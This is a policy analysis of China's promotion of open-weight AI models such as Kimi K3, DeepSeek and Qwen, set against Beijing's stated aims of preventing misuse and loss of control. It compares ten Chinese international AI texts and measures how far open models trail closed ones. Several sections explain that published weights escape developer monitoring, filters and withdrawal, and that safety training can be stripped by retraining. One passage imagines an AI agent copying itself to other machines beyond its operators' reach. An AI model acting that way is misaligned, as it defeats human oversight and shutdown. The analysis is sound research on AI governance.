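# China's promotion of open-source AI and the risks of frontier misuse and loss of control

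## Open weights, frontier risks and the Chinese models in question

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download. China's government promotes such models abroad as a way to share AI with poorer countries, and it also insists that AI must stay secure and under human control. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the whole model for download. The next day President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Full text*, the official English version of his speech, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and asked them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Wire China (2026) discussed the launch and the speech together and concluded that open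 models had so far suited both Beijing and the Chinese AI industry, but that limits might now be necessary.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how it answers, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so running it requires data-centre servers rather than a laptop.

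People who use a chatbot on a website never handle the model's weights, which stay on the developer's machines. The same is true of programmers who use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. K3's weights also stayed with its developer, Moonshot, for the model's first eleven days. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run K3. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* added that no outside researcher could confirm its size or reproduce its scores. On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same day Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to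 AI models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the term does not imply that the training data, the source code or the rest of the development process is public. "Open source" traditionally requires more openness, in that people can read, change and reuse a program's source code for any purpose. K3's licence does not meet that standard, because a company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

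Chinese officials and newspapers use the terms more loosely. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026), published by the business news service Yicai, both use the broader term in their headlines. The Chinese word 开源 (kaiyuan) covers both fully open software and open-weight models. Xi also used it in the Chinese text of the speech, printed in People's Daily (2026). An official endorsement of "open source" therefore covers models like K3, regardless of their licences or whether anyone outside the company has seen the training data.

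Publication moves most of the practical control over a model from its developer to whoever has a copy:

| Control | Model on the developer's servers | Copy on someone else's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look through requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Filters | A separate program can block a request or an answer | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have a filter |
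| Bans | The developer can close a user's account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | A corrected version can replace the old one for everybody | The holder can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Copies remain in circulation |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Users cannot reach the weights to undo it | It comes with the copy, but the holder can retrain the model to remove it |

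Only the last of these safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, still works after a model is downloaded, and it works weakly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can strip the guardrails from an open model. The freedom to modify that allows this also makes the model useful to them. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that a company could take a model down from its main release page, but this would have no practical effect because other copies would still be online. A licence remains in force after publication and lets the developer sue a firm that breaks its terms, but it is little help against a user whom the developer cannot see.

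The outer layer of safeguards makes a measurable difference. *Kimi K3*, the description that Moonshot AI provides with the model download, reports how rival models fared on the company's in-house test of 80 programming tasks, some of which concern cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, refused one task and switched to a fallback on 13 others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sent ten to what Moonshot calls its "cyber guard", which refused them. Anyone who runs K3 on their own servers has such a safeguard only if they build it.

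### Misuse and loss of control

A frontier model is at or near the highest capability any model has reached, overall or in one area of risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The dispute over open weights mostly concerns one danger from each of the first two groups.

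Misuse occurs when people deliberately use a model to cause harm, above all through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The model does what its user wants, as when a gang has it write a program to lock a hospital's computers and then demands a ransom.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct it or shut it down. It can cause harm that nobody intended. For example, a company might set an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to manage its servers. If the agent copied itself to machines elsewhere, staff trying to stop it might not find every copy. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Xi used the term 失控 (shikong) in Shanghai. In *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first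 known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

### The Chinese releases

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, started the current run of releases. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, under a licence that let anyone copy and widely reuse them. According to Taboga, R1 was then roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It has since published the weights of V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and V4, in April 2026. The largest version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters.

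Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has been less consistent. Its Qwen series includes many open-weight models, such as a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from July 2025. But in September 2025 the company kept its new flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed. Customers could use the model, which has about a trillion parameters, only through Alibaba's servers. In February 2026 Alibaba released an open flagship again, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* reports that the company then kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max closed.

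Alibaba changed course again in August 2026. On 3 August it announced Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). It did, and Qwen3.8-Max became the first Max-tier model that outsiders could download. But a developer can publish weights and still withhold some of a model's abilities, as Alibaba did here. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the hosted model interprets images, while the downloadable version handles only text.

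Two younger companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Moonshot, now compete for the lead among open models. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 by mid-June. GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, until Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Moonshot had published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and two updates in early 2026. Z.ai followed K3 with GLM-5.3 by 21 August. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and K3 as able to do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. It contrasts them with R1, which it says nobody used for economically valuable work. That judgment of R1 is harsh, but people can now do substantially more with a downloaded model.

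### How far open models trail closed ones

The research institute Epoch AI published the latest general measure of the lag, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, on 29 May 2026. It reported that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an aggregate score of model ability. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

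The lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the gap in points is the distance to the best closed model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch's margins of error for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so a comparison of any single pair is rough, and the average over several months is more reliable. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reached a similar result in June with the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

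Epoch's figure predates both K3 and GLM-5.3, and at launch K3 looked less than four months behind the frontier. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own results are mixed. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Moonshot concedes that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35 per cent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. On a broad test of expert knowledge, taken without tools, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

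Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to measuring the gap with a single number, because it hides which abilities the models share. K3's results support his objection. The Decoder reports that the model did far worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills than its scores on popular benchmarks suggested. For cyber abilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's research, gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Together, these measurements suggest that an American company that puts filters and account checks around a new ability in its API has roughly four to seven months before somebody can download a model with a similar one.

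### Who speaks for China

Several state bodies with different roles shape the policy. The foreign ministry publishes China's international positions, and it issued its own account of Xi's speech on the day he gave it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body, released an action plan for international cooperation on AI around the time of the conference. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, highlights the plan's line about "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South", the developing countries to which China mainly addresses these proposals. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, put forward an initiative on governing AI agents.

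The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls on technology. In the weeks before the conference, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that MOFCOM had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes risks and recommends measures. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, is an intergovernmental body, so its statements are not Chinese law or policy.

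A Chinese open-weight release is good evidence that Beijing tolerates it, but much weaker evidence of a government decision, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are companies and can have commercial reasons for what they do. When Alibaba held back its best model in the spring of 2026, some observers wondered whether the government had asked it to. Webster thinks not, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs. But the companies do not act in isolation from the state. Moonshot launched K3 on the eve of the country's showcase AI conference, and DigiChina's editors call the timing "seemingly coordinated". Webster also argues that officials are evidently not worried enough about the security risks to step in, since the government could restrict open releases but has not.

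Both of Xi's requests are easy to meet for a model too weak to do much damage. They are harder to meet together for a frontier model, because a developer who releases its weights gives up most of the means of controlling it. Have China's leaders and ministries said how to choose between openness and control for such a model, or have they left the conflict unresolved?

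## What China's international texts say about open source and about risk

Between October 2023 and July 2026, China issued or sponsored ten international texts on AI. None of them states when a developer should withhold a model's weights, at least in the wording made public. Most of the texts promote open source and most mention dangers of AI, usually in separate paragraphs. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to connecting the two subjects, with a passage on safety guidelines for open-source communities, but it does not define the passage's key terms.

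### Ten texts and their standing

Xi announced the earliest text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter on Chinese policy and research, calls it the most comprehensive document on international AI governance that China had issued by then. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, presented its main ideas at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

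Three texts followed in 2024. On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as led by China, non-binding and largely symbolic, and noted that the United States co-sponsored it. On 4 July the World AI Conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. On 27 September China proposed the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which combines general goals with offers of help to developing countries.

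Premier Li Qiang opened the next World AI Conference with a speech on 26 July 2025, and the conference adopted the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The last three texts appeared in July 2026. On 16 July, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. On 17 July, Xi gave his speech in Shanghai, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other departments released an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development.

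None of the ten texts is a domestic law or regulation. They are good evidence of what Beijing wants other countries to accept, but any detailed conditions for releasing a model would be in domestic documents such as TC260's frameworks and the draft export controls. The conference, not the government, formally issued the Shanghai Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan. Both still count as Chinese positions because China (2025) submitted them to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025, along with the Initiative and the Capacity-Building Plan. The submission contains each text in Chinese and English, so readers can compare the two versions.

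The evidence for the other texts is thinner, except for Xi's speech, which is available in full in both languages:

- Wu's speech at Bletchley survives in press reports, among them RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), which carries a Reuters story, and in an opinion article, Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*.
- Cao (2025), in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, mostly paraphrases Li's speech.
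- Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* reproduces the UN resolution's passage on open models.
- The founders of WAICO do not appear to have published the full agreement. What is public are summaries, such as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a regional communications body to which Russia and several of its neighbours belong.
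- China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises the NDRC's plan.

If a summary does not mention a duty, the full text may still contain one. The table marks these cases.

### Four questions to each text

| Text | Does it promote open source, and why? | Does it name misuse or loss of control? | Does it link open source to these risks? | Does it give a duty to whoever releases a model? |
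|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Yes, as part of every country's equal right to AI | Misuse by terrorists and criminals; calls for human control | No | None specific to release; developers in general should keep AI under human control |
| Wu at Bletchley, November 2023 (press reports) | Yes, according to Horsfall, to share AI knowledge | Calls for human control | Not in the reports | None reported; Wu proposed testing by risk level |
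| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 (passage on open models) | Notes that it helps to spread AI's benefits | "Potential risks", without naming them | Yes, in general terms | None in this passage |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | No; it mentions only "openness" | Misuse, hacking and malware; calls for controllability | No | None |
| Capacity-Building Plan, September 2024 | Yes, for cooperation with developing countries | Neither; calls for controllability | Only through the words "in a responsible manner" | To act responsibly, undefined |
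| Li's speech, July 2025 (press report) | Yes, for shared technical progress | Deep fakes and "AI proliferation" | Not in the report | None reported |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, for lower costs and wider access | Misuse; calls for controllability | Partly: it ties open source to safety, but not to misuse | Safety guidelines for communities, still to be clarified; no test or threshold for release |
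| WAICO agreement, July 2026 (summaries) | Yes, according to the RCC; no reason given | Neither; calls for safe AI | Not in the summaries | None reported |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Yes, for innovation and growth | Both | No | None |
| NDRC action plan, July 2026 (summaries) | Yes, for a shared global ecosystem | Neither; calls for cooperation on safety | Partly: the ecosystem should be "secure, and well-governed" | None reported |

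### Open source as a right

The 2023 Initiative treats open source as a matter of equality between states. The relevant paragraph begins by stating that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It then calls on them to share knowledge and "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". It ends by opposing exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had begun to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier.

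The request is shorter and softer in Chinese. It reads 开源人工智能技术 ("to open-source AI technology"), with 开源 used as a verb, and has no counterpart to the English words "terms" and "to the public". The main verb is 鼓励 ("encourage"), where the English has "call for". A model like Kimi K3 easily fits the Chinese wording but would not meet a strict reading of the English, because its licence restricts large companies that sell access to models.

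Other paragraphs of the Initiative address risk. One calls on countries to fight the "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Another proposes a system for testing AI by level of risk, with "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter rules for more dangerous kinds of AI. The same paragraph calls on organisations that develop AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control" and to build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace.

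This is the clearest duty that any of the ten texts places on developers. A company that publishes weights could hardly fulfil it if it is taken literally, since the company cannot monitor or trace copies on other people's servers. That is an inference, because the drafters do not mention published weights. They wrote fifteen months before DeepSeek released R1 and may not have had open-weight models in mind.

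Two general principles in the Initiative might help to decide a conflict between openness and safety, but they could lead to different decisions. China asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which suggests weighing one against the other, so a large enough benefit could justify some danger. It also says that AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning public safety. The Chinese word for "premise", 前提, means a precondition, so under this principle a developer should not publish a model that endangers the public, however useful it would be to poorer countries. The Initiative applies neither principle to open source.

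Wu repeated much of this at Bletchley. RTHK quotes him asking for tests based on risk levels and for AI that "always remains under human control". Horsfall quotes him calling for cooperation to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms". RTHK's story, Concordia AI's account and Xinhua's official report, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, concentrate on safety and leave out the call for open source. The quotation is still probably genuine, because it matches the English text of the Initiative almost word for word, and both Concordia AI and Xinhua confirm that Wu was promoting the Initiative at the summit. If so, China asked for open source and human control in a single speech, at a meeting about the dangers of the most advanced models, though no report describes Wu explaining how to combine them.

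### One sentence on the risks of open models

The UN resolution of July 2024 is the only one of the ten texts known to mention the benefits and risks of open models in the same sentence. Its preamble notes the benefits of "open-source software, open models and open data", and then "the potential risks". The term "open models" is closer to what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish than the 2023 phrase "open-source terms". The resolution also describes openness as one option "among other methods and business models", so a state that prefers closed models could support it too.

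A preamble gives the background to a resolution and is not binding. The sentence also does not specify the risks. Because the United States and many other countries co-sponsored the resolution, we cannot tell from the final text whether the reference to risk was China's idea. China has stood by the resolution, however, and Xi listed its adoption among China's contributions to AI governance in his 2026 speech.

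The Shanghai Declaration, issued three days after the resolution, does not mention open source (开源 in Chinese), though it advocates "the spirit of openness and shared benefit" and seeks to avoid technical barriers. It covers misuse in more detail than the Initiative, mentioning hacking and malware, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. It still aims for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, but no longer assigns that task to developers. It replaces "human control" with "human decision-making and supervision", a phrase that appears only in a sentence about using AI to prevent AI risks.

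Open source appeared again that September in the Capacity-Building Plan, which says China's AI industry is ready to "build open-source and inclusive AI communities in a responsible manner". The Chinese for the qualification, 以负责任态度, means "with a responsible attitude". The plan does not elaborate, and the phrase could cover anything from respecting licences to testing a model for its ability to help build weapons. Under a separate heading on safety, the plan supports joint risk assessments and common UN standards that "take into account the interests of developing countries". That might be a reason to oppose any rule that cut poorer countries off from strong open models, although the plan does not say so.

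### The 2025 Action Plan

When Li spoke in Shanghai in July 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had been available for six months. According to Cao, Li said that China actively promotes open source and wants to work with other countries on both software and hardware. Li also listed risks that had attracted wide attention: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation". Cao does not explain "AI proliferation", which could refer to the spread of powerful models, which open release speeds up, or to the growing use of AI.

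Li, China's premier, also said publicly that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. He was speaking of AI in general.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), issued the same day, contains more about open source than any of the other texts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version. Point 5, on an open and innovative ecosystem, presents open source as a practical way to lower the cost of developing and using AI, avoid duplicate investment and make AI services more accessible. Point 4 promises to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", but in connection with power supply, networks and data centres.

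Four phrases in point 5 could be read as safeguards.

The first is "secure, reliable open-source platforms". A platform here is a site like Hugging Face, whose operator can make it secure by checking uploads for malicious code and preventing tampering with files. These measures protect the people who download a model, but not other people from what users do with it. A secure site could still distribute a model that helps criminals break into hospital computer systems.

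The text next mentions an "open-source compliance system". In the software industry, open-source compliance usually means following licence terms, such as crediting the original programmers. The phrase could also cover safety law, but the text doesn't specify what the system would check or who would run it.

The third phrase, that countries should "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities", is the most promising. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an alternative English version on the Digital Watch site, has "technical security guidelines". Security guidelines might explain how to fix vulnerabilities in shared code, while safety guidelines might call for testing a model for dangerous abilities before uploading it. The official English supports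 the safety reading, but the Chinese allows both. In either case, the guidelines are for communities, the groups that share and maintain the software, and the plan does not mention the company that decides whether to publish a model. The verb "clarify" also suggests that the rules were not yet settled.

The last phrase, which calls for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源), is the closest the plan comes to a threshold. It implies that some resources are sensitive and that countries may treat them differently. The plan does not define "sensitive", which could refer to personal data, military technology, trade secrets or dangerous abilities, or specify who decides. Read literally, the phrase does not require anyone to withhold sensitive resources. A government that later wanted to restrict frontier weights could cite it, but a company that wanted to publish them could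 reply that nobody had classed them as sensitive.

The surrounding text supports a modest reading of all four. The resources it names for countries to share are technical documentation and instructions for using APIs, and it then covers compatibility between products. The words "model" and "weights" do not appear in point 5. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about ordinary software sharing. They may have chosen broad terms so that stricter rules could follow, but the wording does not show this.

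Point 10 covers risk management. It calls on countries to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches", build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. Tiered management could solve the problem that point 5 leaves open. Regulators could sort models by capability, allow anyone to publish those in the lower tiers, and require developers of the most dangerous ones to keep the weights private. Point 10 does not propose this, and it does not mention open source or specify what should happen to a model in the highest tier.

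The plan's one specific measure against misuse, to "explore traceability management systems for AI services", is poorly suited to open-weight models. It would cover a company that hosts an open model for paying customers, but not a criminal group that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, because the group is not using anyone's service.

This aim is narrower than the Initiative's. In 2023 China wanted developers to make AI technologies traceable. By 2025 the wording covered services, and countries had only to "explore" the idea. Tiered management also changed from something to "carry out" to something to explore. These changes would suit a country whose companies had become leading publishers of open weights, but the record does not show why they happened, and different drafters may simply have chosen different words. The wording on testing did not weaken. The Chinese text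 went from "promote the establishment" of a testing system (推动建立) in 2023 to "establish" (建立) in 2025.

The plan does not connect the results of testing a model with the decision to release it. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Point 5 encourages the company to contribute to open-source communities on a secure platform and to follow whatever guidelines those communities adopt. Point 10 favours testing the model and placing it in a risk tier. The plan allows the company to do all of this and then publish the weights, but also to keep the model closed on the ground that the technology is sensitive.

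Point 12 encourages leading countries to build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country could accept another's tests. That would be useful for models that anyone can download. But it too leaves open whether a developer must have a model assessed before publishing it.

### Xi's speech in Chinese and English

Xi organised his 2026 speech around four "observations". In the first, on openness and innovation, he gives an economic reason for open source: AI is a "new engine of world economic growth", and countries should seize a historic opportunity. In the second, on risk, he asks countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He does not mention open source in the second observation, or misuse and control in the first.

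Xi did not turn to the Global South until his fourth observation, on solidarity and global governance, and he did not mention open source there either. Later in the speech he promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, new cooperation centres with regional organisations, and the use of an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. He called China a provider of "international public goods" in AI without naming open models among them. The argument from equality, which had introduced open source in 2023, now appeared in a different part of the programme. A listener could still connect the two, since free models are attractive to countries with little money, but Xi did not make that connection.

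The second observation also contains a sentence that favours openness, in which Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was presumably thinking of foreign restrictions on China, but the principle applies to anyone who limits access to a model for national security reasons. If China withheld its own best models on that ground, it would have to explain why its case was different.

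The official translation is mostly close to the Chinese, with some differences in emphasis:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 鼓励开源开放、合作共享 | Encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" |
| 推动构建……体系 | Promote the building of … systems | "put in place" |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Give equal weight to development and security | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
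| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The two versions agree on open source, and both use the mild verb "encourage". The English is firmer on safety. It describes countries putting laws and warning systems in place, while the Chinese describes them promoting the construction of such systems. The English also replaces an old formula that gives development and security equal weight with an emphasis on safety alone. The Initiative used the same four characters, 安全并重, and its official English kept the equal weight. Someone who reads only the 2026 English could therefore conclude that Xi ranked safety above development, which the Chinese does not support.

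The last row matters most for frontier models. The Chinese sentence has the form "the more X, the more Y" (越……越): the faster AI advances, the more accurately countries must keep it on a beneficial course, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The English mentions AI's "staggering speed" but omits the principle that precautions should keep up with the technology. Releasing weaker models openly and restricting the strongest would fit that principle well. Xi did not propose such a policy, however, and stricter testing followed by open release would fit the principle too.

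Xi also used 失控, "loss of control", in the same sentence. The term does not appear in the public wording of the other nine texts. They tend to use "controllable", which usually appears with "safe" and "reliable" in Chinese policy documents. Unlike "loss of control", which is an event that governments have to prepare for, "controllable" describes a quality that a system should have.

Xi's Chinese phrase for keeping AI under human control, 始终处于人类控制之下, repeats the 2023 Initiative character for character. The phrase does not appear in the texts in between (the Shanghai Declaration, the Capacity-Building Plan and the 2025 Action Plan), so Xi was reviving it. But he changed who has to act on it. The subject of the 2023 sentence was developers. The 2026 sentence has no subject in Chinese, and in English the subject is "we", which in context means all countries. A developer could take this to mean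 that control is the government's job. It could also mean that governments should impose duties on developers, since Xi asks for "laws and regulations" in the same passage.

Xi's other instruments are technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Monitoring can reveal that people are misusing an open model, and an early warning can reach a developer before release. Once the weights are released, an emergency response can protect possible targets or shut down particular servers, but it cannot retrieve the copies. A law can stop the developer from publishing the weights. Xi's list allows for such a law but does not require one.

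### WAICO and the planning commission's plan

Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (WAICO) in 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China a year later. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia are among the 29 founding members. WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, it aims to promote international cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives much the same account. Neither official summary mentions open source, misuse or loss of control.

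The RCC's summary lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and "supporting an open-source ecosystem". Six of the 29 founders belong to the RCC, so it probably had good access to the agreement, but its summary does not quote the clause. The summary lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives rather than its functions, so on this account WAICO has a specific role in supporting open source but only a general commitment to safety.

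PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* credits WAICO with a stronger role in managing risk. The functions it lists include coordinating rules for classifying large models by risk, and joint work on detecting deepfakes and responding to cross-border AI attacks. Common risk classes would be a sensible first step towards a threshold for publishing weights. But PolicyCN is reporting a commentary, which also praises the worldwide availability of Qwen and DeepSeek "without geopolitical conditions". Until the members publish the agreement, it is hard to know whether they have given WAICO the task of classifying models or whether this is only the commentator's proposal.

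The NDRC's plan, released the next day, has eight initiatives. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists "open-source ecosystem sharing" and "collaboration on AI safety governance" as two of them. The plan therefore puts the two subjects in separate initiatives, much as the 2025 plan put them in separate points (5 and 10).

The open-source initiative includes some language on safety. According to China Daily, it encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together and foster a global ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". "Well-governed" goes a little further than the "secure, reliable" platforms of 2025 because it implies that somebody sets rules. The published summaries do not specify who would set these rules or whether they would cover model releases.

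The safety initiative seems to add little. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), a report reprinted from a Chinese telecommunications newspaper, says the initiative advocates open platforms for sharing best practices and promoting cooperation on AI safety, which is nearly the same as the last sentence of point 10 in the 2025 Action Plan. The report also describes a separate plan on AI ethics, released at the conference under the guidance of the industry ministry, that covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and includes "risk classification and tiered prevention and control". This plan leaves each country to act according to its own circumstances, which is awkward for open weights because a model that one country allows its companies to publish is immediately available in all the others.

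Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the NDRC's plan never names WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If Trivium is right, WAICO will start with separate assignments to share open-source AI and to cooperate on safety, and its members will have to decide whether a rule on frontier weights falls under either.

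## The case for open release as a means of equity

People who defend open release on grounds of equity start from the fact that most countries lack the resources to train a frontier model. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, a large electricity supply and engineers whom few employers can afford. When a developer publishes a model's weights, those countries can run and adapt the finished model, and nobody can take it back. That permanence, which critics see as the main danger of open weights, is a large part of the attraction for advocates of equity.

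### Access for countries that cannot train a model

Gomes (2026) makes the argument most fully in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, relies on a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that rent out computing power. They found such regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries had regions with GPUs, the chips that run large models. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes argues that a country without GPUs cannot train its own model, however good its strategy or its engineers. It can run a limited model on ordinary servers or send its data abroad to someone else's model. Open weights let it get around part of the problem, because someone else has already paid for the training.

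Chinese officials and companies say much the same. The State Council, China's cabinet, argues in its AI Plus policy that AI must not "become a game for rich countries and rich people" (quoted in The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South*, 2026). Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* says that most small organisations cannot afford to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and that Alibaba absorbs this cost for them. A speaker named Wang, quoted in China Daily, says that a company opening its weights is really sharing the computing power and electricity it used in training. Chinese scholars of innovation policy call the result an innovation commons, a stock of technology that many people use and improve, though few of them could have created it.

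The savings can be large. Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. According to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), he adapted the model with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He estimates that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. The estimate is his own, reported by a state news agency, and it covers only one alternative supplier. A cheaper closed model might have narrowed the gap considerably.

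Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages and jobs that its developer neglected. For example, a Ugandan coffee grower exchanges information about crops and farm management using Sunflower, a language model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The example comes from 国际在线's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of a New York Times report on African developers.

Poor countries could instead rent access to models, which is getting cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If prices keep falling like that, a poor country will be able to afford a good deal of AI without holding any weights. But Gomes argues that it would then depend on a foreign platform instead of foreign hardware, and its data would still go abroad.

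### Independence from foreign suppliers

Users who download a model avoid the risk of losing access that comes with a hosted one. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, which she counts among the export controls on AI. Anyone abroad who had built a product on Fable 5 alone had to find a replacement or wait.

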